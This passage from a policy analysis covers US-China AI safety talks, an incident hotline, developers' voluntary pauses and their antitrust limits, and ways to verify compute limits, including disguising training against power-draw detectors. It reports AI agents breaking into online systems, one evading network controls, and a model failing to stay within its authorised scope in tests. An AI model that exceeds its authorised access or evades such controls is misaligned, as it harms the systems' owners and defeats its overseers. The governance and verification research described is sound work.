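Triolo thinks the likely trigger for notification is an agent gaining unauthorised access to online systems. Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's standard but not Chan's, since the agent saw only aggregate statistics and file names. A low threshold would produce many reports and reveal many weaknesses, but a high one might leave out early signs that a type of agent is getting out of control. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. However, a victim often can't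 tell at first which it is facing. Sisson also thinks that news of anything affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

Each government would need to make an agency responsible for the AI hotline, with staff who can answer at any hour and understand what the other side is describing. Triolo suggests that technical staff could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffs it and how much each government prioritises it. Earlier hotlines between the two countries give reason for concern. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that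 the governments also agreed in September 2026 to speed up their work on military crisis communications. If they have both a military line and an AI line, they will need a rule for deciding which one to use.

**Domestic reporting duties.** A government cannot tell another government about incidents that its own companies have not reported to it. In the United States, the main reporting duties come from individual states. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and a similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027. Those reports go to state officials, who have no part in diplomacy. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. However, its rules were written for attacks and failures on an operator's own network, so they may not cover an agent that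 breaks into somebody else's.

Both governments could fill these gaps at home without trusting each other. A country that made its developers report incidents quickly would be better protected even if the other country never used the channel. Progress on domestic rules would therefore be a good sign that a government takes incidents seriously, but not that it trusts its rival.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

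In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described the coming Shenzhen round as a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The United States could do everything he offered, including exchanging testing methods, while continuing to race. The offer conceded little, and the main risk was that American testers might reveal more about their models than they learned about China's.

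The American account of the leaders' meeting on 19 November also comes mainly from Bessent. He told CNBC the next day that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions", and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The first promise is broader because it would cover a drone's choice of a single target, while the second might cover only the decision to launch an offensive. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that he linked to cyberattacks.

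Trump says he and Xi both favour minimal safeguards, but the only first-hand source for this is Trump's own interview with the broadcaster NBC. *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a report by the Romanian site Realitatea, takes its account of the interview from Reuters.

The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Global Times, which relies on the state news agency, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and should ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is a proposal, whereas Bessent described something the leaders had already agreed. Global Times mentions neither military decisions nor minimal safeguards. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic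 stability". The plan could in principle include AI.

Bessent could be right even though China has not confirmed his account, since governments often leave things out of their summaries. But the leaders put other matters in writing that day, in a four-point declaration they adopted with Vladimir Putin. Realitatea lists strategic stability, international security, supplies of oil products and reform of the United Nations among the declaration's subjects, but not AI. Perhaps AI was left out because Russia was a party. Still, an understanding that neither leader has signed and only one side has described would be easy to abandon.

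The military understanding would be the most demanding of these steps if both sides kept it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. In a war, a side that waited for human approval could lose to one that secretly didn't, so a government that relied on this promise would be showing considerable trust. There is no sign that either government relies on it. American military policy already requires human judgement over the use of force, so the United States had nothing to change, and neither government has announced a change of doctrine.

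Liao also worries that commanders may come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. A human would still formally approve each decision, so both governments could say they had kept their word.

### What each government will accept

Trump made his remark against "globalist" regulation to other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, on the day he met Xi. He also opposed anything that might control or restrain AI and said "we will not allow this to happen", Interfax-Ukraine reports. If he rejects anything that restrains AI, the minimal safeguards he discussed with Xi can hardly slow its development, even though an agreement with China alone might not count as globalist. In a post before the September summit, he had already ruled out negotiating limits on AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times.

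He also doubts that China restrains itself. In a CBS interview quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, he said that he did not mind safeguards himself but that China had none. He is wrong about China, which requires developers of public chatbots to register them and pass a security assessment. In September he had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax and suggested that some of the people spreading them might be helping China. A president who believes this would probably see a Chinese proposal to slow down as a trick. Jervis set out his conditions with this kind of mistaken belief about a rival in mind.

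Beijing has made no public offer to slow down either. In May its spokesman spoke of promoting AI's development as well as improving its governance, and Xi spoke at the White House of a responsibility to "develop and manage AI for good". Trump has gone further, claiming that China shares the American refusal to accept limits, but China has not publicly confirmed this. An American official, however, told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks reflected growing concern in China over whether either government could contain the technology. This account is second-hand, but if officials in Washington believe it, they have some reason to think that Beijing increasingly fears a shared loss.

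| Kind of restraint | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Proposed it in September 2026 | Agreed to it |
| Common testing | Bessent expected to exchange methods | Accepts talks on risks, with no public commitment on tests |
| Limits on military uses | Human control of nuclear use; humans in other military decisions, by Bessent's account | Human control of nuclear use; AI in general "under human control" |
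| Limits on training | Trump rejects them | No public offer; Trump says that China rejects them too |
| Worldwide rules | Trump rejects them | Wants the United Nations to have a central role |

American accusations of copying make an exchange on testing harder. The accusations concern distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Mehta counts distillation among the issues that block cooperation.

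Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the conduct it describes would break Anthropic's terms of use, not a promise by the Chinese government. The accusation is therefore weak evidence about how Beijing would treat an agreement, but it does affect what Americans are willing to share. Details of how a model fails a safety test may also help a rival build a better model, and officials who think Chinese developers copy whatever they can reach will want to withhold them.

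### After the November round

China's commerce ministry had said that the next AI session would take place before the end of November. Experts VOA interviewed before Shenzhen set a low standard for success: an initial exchange of information about recent incidents, safety practices and each side's view of the risks. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December. Outsiders have no evidence of a useful conversation, so the November round cannot yet count as a promise kept. The officials may still have had one in private, where talks can be more honest than in public.

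The next occasion for the two leaders to meet is the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, in Miami on 14–15 December. In September the two governments agreed to support each other as hosts, and both leaders planned to attend, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump has since said Xi will come. But on 4 December Trump said only that China would take part in some way, according to the Greek news site MyPortal.

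Trade will probably take up most of any meeting in Miami. Officials announced no tariff cuts in Shenzhen, so any cuts, and the future of the truce that ends on 10 January, now seem to depend on a Miami meeting. A published threshold for the incident channel, or the names of the offices that will run it, would be a more informative result than another statement about human control.

### Building confidence or gaining time

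Supporters of the talks mostly hope for small gains. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim was to begin discussing how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sisson thinks that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, makes a similar argument about farm trade, suggesting that starting with something relatively easy can build mutual trust.

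A kept promise builds little trust if an insincere government would probably have kept it too. Suppose Washington sees a 50 per cent chance that Beijing is sincere. If a sincere government would attend the next round of talks 95 per cent of the time and an insincere one 90 per cent of the time, Beijing's attendance raises Washington's trust only to about 51 per cent. If the step instead required enough sacrifice that an insincere government would take it only 30 per cent of the time, while a sincere one would still take it 95 per cent of the time, trust would rise to 76 per cent. Reporting an embarrassing accident before the victim had noticed it might be a step of that kind. More rounds of talks would add little trust themselves, although they may be needed to prepare such a step.

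McGuire, the former National Security Council official, is more doubtful. He thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most the two countries can achieve, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. Shenzhen has since added only an unwritten understanding, which supports his view. Even so, he thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

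If McGuire is right about the cause, the limit could change, because China might catch up or conclude that it can't. The superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each could destroy the other, and if China were no longer second, Beijing would be less likely to see a ceiling on training as a plan to keep it in second place. But by most estimates of China's chip industry, catching up would take years, and the race models suggest that the most dangerous period could be when two rivals are nearly level.

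A more suspicious interpretation is that one side is talking to gain time. China could use a calm period to build its own chips, and the United States could use one to find other sources of minerals and extend its lead. This fits the trade truce quite well, because each government held back measures that would have hurt the other. It fits the AI talks less well, because one side gains time only if the other delays something, and so far the talks have delayed nothing in AI. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and neither country has slowed its developers. The suspicion would become much more serious if one side proposed a pause during negotiations, since a government that stopped while talks dragged on would lose ground every month.

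On present evidence, the talks are worth continuing because they require little of either country, and McGuire's estimate of what they can achieve looks about right for the near future. Officials who have met and have each other's phone numbers would be useful in an emergency even if they didn't trust each other.

### Good relations between leaders

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem between them "as long as you and I are in charge." But Trump's term ends in January 2029, whereas Xi faces no term limit, so Chinese officials have to consider whether the next president will keep American promises. They have reason to doubt it, because Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI, and the talks that Biden's officials began in Geneva did not continue under Trump until he and Xi made their own agreement.

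Trust between states also has to extend to people who did not take part in the leaders' talks, because personal warmth between leaders can't put their understandings into practice. Domestic politics already affects the American side, where Trump's party lost ground in the November midterm elections and his team remains divided over how much to regulate AI. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai told Global Times that the elections had not altered Trump's basic approach to China, but that working teams on both sides now had to carry out what the leaders had agreed.

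Good relations between leaders do help in other ways. Leaders who get along can order reluctant officials to meet, and in a crisis each is more likely to take the other's call and to believe that an accident was unintentional. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came to trust each other too, but they turned that trust into the INF Treaty. The US Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5, and inspections under it continued until 2001, long after both men had left office. Trump and Xi have produced nothing comparable on AI. The incident channel could outlast them if staff, written procedures and reporting laws supported it, but an unwritten understanding on military AI would probably depend on the two men who reached it.

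### What other countries add

The United Nations gives every country a voice, which matters to those that could suffer from AI without building it. In 2024, before the change of US administration, the United States and China each sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI. In 2025, the Assembly created an independent scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can bind a government. The panel could help produce shared standards of evidence, but the United States voted against appointing its members in February 2026, which weakens the panel's influence in the country where it matters most. China supports a central role for the UN and also calls its talks with Washington an "important pathway" to worldwide governance, so it does not seem to regard the two as alternatives.

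The network of national AI safety institutes is more technical. Its founding members in November 2024 included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, and they have tested the same models together, partly to learn why different testers get different results. This work helps prepare the common tests that a conditional promise would need. China does not belong to the network, although it set up a counterpart association in 2025. Singapore has working relations with both the United States and China, and could pass methods between them without either having to admit the other's inspectors.

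Other countries also need their own warnings. Australia is the best-documented victim of an AI agent from abroad, and its government would have learned nothing from a channel between Washington and Beijing.

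## The conduct of AI developers

The companies that train AI models are rivals, like the two governments. A developer that slows down for safety may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't. Governments would have less to negotiate if developers could restrain one another without a treaty. Even if they can't, their record may show which conditions are missing.

### Five factors

In 2019 Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* what would make rival developers more likely to take enough care. They describe a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them spent enough on safety, but each expects to gain by spending less and moving faster. Companies that cooperate on safety can still compete on everything else. A company that expects its rival to cooperate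 with probability p should do the same if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

where a is its payoff if both take care, b if it alone does, c if it alone cuts corners and d if both do. Five things therefore help: high trust (p), a large shared gain (a), low exposure (a b that is not too bad), a small advantage from defecting (a low c) and a large shared loss (a low d).

The worked example with two states has the same form and shows why Askell and colleagues expect a close race to make cooperation harder. With an expected loss L of 4, a party will restrain itself only if it thinks there is at least a 1/3 chance that its rival will too. If the race is so close that racing alone is worth one unit more, the required chance rises to 1/2.

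### What became of the Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety policy defining which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below an intolerable level. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original 16.

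Several signatories missed the Paris deadline. By the end of 2025, METR had counted 12 companies with published safety policies, none of them Chinese. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) finds that the leading developers' policies set triggers for stricter safeguards, name who decides, and commit the company to hold back a model that lacks those safeguards. However, because each company writes its own policy, it can also change it.

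In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic repeated the reasoning in a June essay, arguing that a slowdown that "lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe (quoted in Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). It also wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so too.

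The pledge already depended on rivals in 2025, when Anthropic noted that it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. Mengesha sees this as a relaxation of commitments. The exception resembles tit for tat, but a company that responds to a rival's carelessness by being careless itself increases the danger for everyone. Anthropic may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, but the exception frees a company from its promise in the very situation where it would be tempted to break it.

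### Endorsements of a slower pace

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which did not commit their employers to anything. According to Fortune (2026), the letter said the world lacked the tools to pace progress deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards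 and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction, but neither seems to have made a matching pledge that day.

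Three days later Mark Zuckerberg, the main dissenter, suggested that the industry did not need a joint slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta had therefore given up more by delaying the model than Musk had by agreeing to a slowdown.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

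Self-regulation has worked better in some industries than in others. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 to inspect plants and spread good practice. Askell and colleagues report that observers generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, perhaps because the government's nuclear regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties. The White House accord has no such regulator. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), there were still no new laws by the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

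### Delays that cost something

Some developers did pause work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. In September, after another agent had evaded its network controls, OpenAI announced a much wider pause on training its most capable models and letting them use tools. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

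Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks in the summer. On 30 November it announced that it had postponed the start of its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January. It is also testing a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to make the next generation more capable.

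Six weeks is a significant delay when the leading developers are only months apart. But smaller research continues and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Better security also protects Anthropic's own property, and the company could afford to wait because it had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before the announcement. Outsiders can't tell how much sooner it would have started if it had cared less about safety.

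Other delays were involuntary. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities, according to Fortune. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is more reserved, writing in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice.

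### How the five factors look now

| Factor | Record | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge on evaluators, but Anthropic will not promise to stop while close rivals continue | Partly |
| Shared gain | Leaders that slow down together gain time for safety work and keep their places; smaller companies mostly see new costs | For the leaders |
| Low exposure | A company can survive a delay of weeks, but probably not a year's delay that nobody else matches | For short delays |
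| Small advantage from defecting | The leaders are close together, and AI increasingly speeds up AI research | No |
| Shared loss | One company's accident alarmed the whole industry, though Meta saw no need for a joint response | Increasingly |

The incidents of 2026 mainly affected the last factor. Amodei wrote that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. According to reporting cited by Ya Libnan, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic now believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones.

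The advantage from defecting has probably also grown, because a company that gets a better model first can use it to build the next one. In his second essay, Amodei proposes a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. With this delay, a company that rushed would gain less from its early lead. The rule would work only if it also bound rivals, including those in China.

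### Chinese developers

The companies that endorsed a slower pace in September and signed the accord were all American. Chinese developers have also made promises. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, signed safety commitments drafted by a state-linked industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and protect data, but they named no level of danger at which they would stop. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI that does set such "red lines". The laboratory then tested leading models against them.

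No major Chinese developer appears to have announced that it delayed a model for fear of losing control of it. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because Chinese companies disclose less about unreleased models, and the government's security assessment may delay releases without public notice. Still, American developers cannot point to a sacrifice by a Chinese competitor when asked whether China would slow down too. Many of the best Chinese models are also open-weight, so a developer that discovered a danger after release could not recall the model.

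### What competition law forbids

American law treats a slowdown that a company chooses alone very differently from one it agrees on with its rivals. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and Felstead argues that a joint pause could count as one because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

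The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until the danger had been dealt with. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A contract among all the companies would be the riskiest design, and separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend. Felstead points out that the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that make a pause work would also prove in court that an agreement exists.

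Safety might not be a good defence in an antitrust case. An association of engineers told the US Supreme Court that price competition would endanger the public, and the Court rejected the argument as an attack on the purpose of the law. A judge might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini claim the developers' public support for the essay amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers say the coordination began with the July letter, whose signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They don't object to a company slowing down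 on its own.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because they were discussing different things. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that official guidance from 2014 gives companies room to share technical information about cyber threats, but does not necessarily settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or release dates. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) says that a law protecting joint research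 expressly excludes agreements to restrict output.

The legal problem would largely disappear if Congress ordered the companies to slow down, because they would be obeying a statute rather than conspiring. The same would be true if Congress turned an international limit into domestic law. Competition law therefore makes it harder for American developers to replace an agreement between states with one of their own.

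### Starting with partial arrangements

Mengesha recommends beginning with preparation for a joint emergency response, as an easier step than a pause. Developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and leave open how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. If a model copied itself out of a developer's network, companies and governments might have to discuss a joint response for the first time during the emergency. Companies underinvest in such preparation because everyone shares the benefit while each company bears its own costs.

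Under Mengesha's proposal, a public authority would keep a registry of emergency plans. Developers, cloud providers and government agencies would each file in advance what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. One reason to share plans is that uncertainty discourages cooperation. In experiments where players had to contribute enough to avert a climate disaster, contributions collapsed when nobody knew exactly how much was enough, even though the players wanted to cooperate.

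Mengesha considers a global arrangement unrealistic given the current mistrust. He would start with one country, two friendly governments or a group of companies, and make their procedures compatible so that others could join later. Critics object that a partial arrangement is irrelevant if important players stay out. He replies that the members still learn how the others would respond, and that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later.

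I find this convincing for emergency plans, since a company with a good plan is better off even if its rival has none. It is much less convincing for limits on training, because every developer that stays out gains on those that join. Mengesha also accepts that companies may file plans they don't intend to carry out. And even if lasting arrangements usually began small, as he argues, most small arrangements may fail to grow.

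### From voluntary to binding limits

Voluntary delays are weak evidence of how developers would behave under a binding limit. They may make companies look less willing to accept one than they are, or more willing, since each company decides when its own delay begins and ends. Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, so Anthropic's delay is little reason to think that it would accept a low ceiling on training. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman came closer to supporting a ceiling the same day, when they proposed shared limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become.

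The delays may also make companies look less willing to stop than they are. A developer that refuses to stop alone might stop if its rivals had to as well, as Anthropic said in June.

Support for regulation is hard to interpret too. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large developers can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. A rule that suits Anthropic may still be good, but a company's support for rules that weigh more on its competitors doesn't show that it would accept being the one most burdened.

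Some of the companies' conduct could help governments carry out an international limit on training. To do so, the United States would need an authority that can stop a training run, and Amodei's proposed legislation would create one. Evaluators who already work inside the companies could tell that authority how training is done.

The same companies may make an agreement with China harder. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. These views are consistent, since a secure lead would give American developers more room to slow down. But Beijing will probably be less likely to trust a safety proposal if its best-known advocate also wants to keep the chip controls.

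## Studies of verification as a substitute for trust

Governments that distrust each other's promises might still accept evidence that those promises are being kept. If inspectors could establish how much computing power a country was using to train AI, its rival would have less need to guess at its intentions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers strong verification crucial in both "trust but verify" and "distrust and verify" situations. Whether verification can remove the need for trust entirely depends on how well the checks work and on what a government must accept before they can begin.

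### Counting chips

Scher and colleagues propose a rule against using more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model. Inspectors can't measure a training run's FLOP directly, so they have to calculate it from how many chips ran, how fast and for how long. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, which is three days on 10,000 chips, a month on 1,000 or five years on 16. The 16 H100s that the draft agreement lets people keep outside monitored facilities are therefore a fairly small risk under this rule.

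*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that operators have accurately described the computing they declare, and that nobody is doing large amounts of undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres.

Each government would first declare its AI chips and the data centres that hold them. Foreign inspectors would then visit, count the chips and install cameras to check that none left. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, governments could start this immediately, because it requires access to buildings but no new technology. However, no government appears to have opened its AI data centres to a rival in this way.

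Chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers in known places. The delay in each answer would show roughly how far the chip was from the server. A government could then check locations without visits, but the chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their advanced packaging. Inspectors could therefore track each chip from the factory to a monitored site, and governments could halt production if tracking failed. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today because nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier AI chips.

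### Checking what the chips did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips have been computing. In "compute accounting", the operator records each chip's work, and inspectors confirm as much of the record as they can. They then work out whether the unconfirmed hours of chip time would be enough for a prohibited run.

Suppose a data centre has 1,000 H100s, which provide about 720,000 chip-hours a month. If inspectors confirm that 650,000 of those went to permitted work, the remaining 70,000 are only a tenth of what a 10²⁴ FLOP run needs. But the same gap every month would add up to more than a full run within a year, so inspectors have to keep a running total across all of a country's sites.

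The most direct way to confirm a record is to repeat a sample of the work and compare the results. This requires a data centre that both governments trust not to leak the models and data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list building such centres among the unsolved problems.

Measurements from outside the chip could reduce how much work inspectors have to repeat. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that nobody had systematically tested whether software could recognise training that an operator had deliberately disguised. Researchers have since begun to do so. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip and distinguished training from other work with 97 per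 cent accuracy, on models their software had not seen. They also tried four disguises. Their improved detector caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of them. Under the fourth, it caught only 48 to 88 per cent until an additional rule raised that to at least 98 per cent.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) describes a detector that checks whether a chip is behaving like the work its operator declared, so it needs no examples of cheating to learn from. In a day-long test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of declared work.

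These results are good, but they come from one chip running a very small model, and frontier training uses thousands of chips. The operator in Kimpson's test also did not adapt to the detector, whereas a government probably would. The method depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work, and if that recording is wrong, the monitor can fail without anyone noticing. Inspectors would therefore have to control the recording inside the rival's data centre. An alarm would show only that the chip did something undeclared, which may have an innocent explanation, so the two governments would also need a procedure for investigating alarms.

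Recognising the type of computing work is easier than measuring how much of it took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) find in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone set only a weak limit on how much computing could be hidden, and that the limit becomes much tighter when inspectors can also repeat the declared work.

Other devices would monitor the data that chips exchange. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one that would record a cluster's network traffic for later checks, but it offers only a schematic design. A simpler proposal is to restrict the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links to one another and a slow link to the outside. The slow link would carry a model's answers to users but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one model across many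 such groups. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that small changes to existing technology would probably be enough for this, but predicts that the vast majority of the methods it reviews will need years of research.

Gabriel Kulp and Mauricio Baker worked together on the study of verification layers, and each co-wrote one of the 2026 papers on power measurements. Because the field is so small, agreement between its papers is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected teams would be.

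### Finding undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden capacity the weakest part of any agreement. Satellites can reliably find data centres of about 10,000 H100s or more, mainly because their cooling equipment is visible, but smaller ones are much harder to detect. Even large sites may be missed if they are deliberately hidden.

This matters more when the ceiling is low. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, so satellites could not enforce that ceiling on their own. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, which the same chips would need about eight years to reach. A higher ceiling is therefore much easier to verify, but it also permits far more capable models.

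Sales records can narrow the search for hidden clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million untraced. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but it is not evidence that one exists.

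Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe rely on people. These are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The other three are security features in the chips, devices that monitor network traffic and sensors that measure power use. The methods that rely on people are the closest to ready, because they need little new technology and governments have used them before. It is unclear how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each person in a secret project had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, a project of 200 people would have an 87 per cent chance of being exposed, and a project of 20 an 18 per cent chance. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, but a government may struggle to convince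 third countries if it can't reveal the source.

All of these checks get harder over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and their agreement would not monitor training below 10²² FLOP. Without the research ban they also propose, governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling and look for smaller sites each time.

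### Hardware that enforces the rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would put a secure processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure designed to resist tampering. The processor could certify what the chip had done without revealing the model, and could also stop the chip from doing certain things. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in late 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

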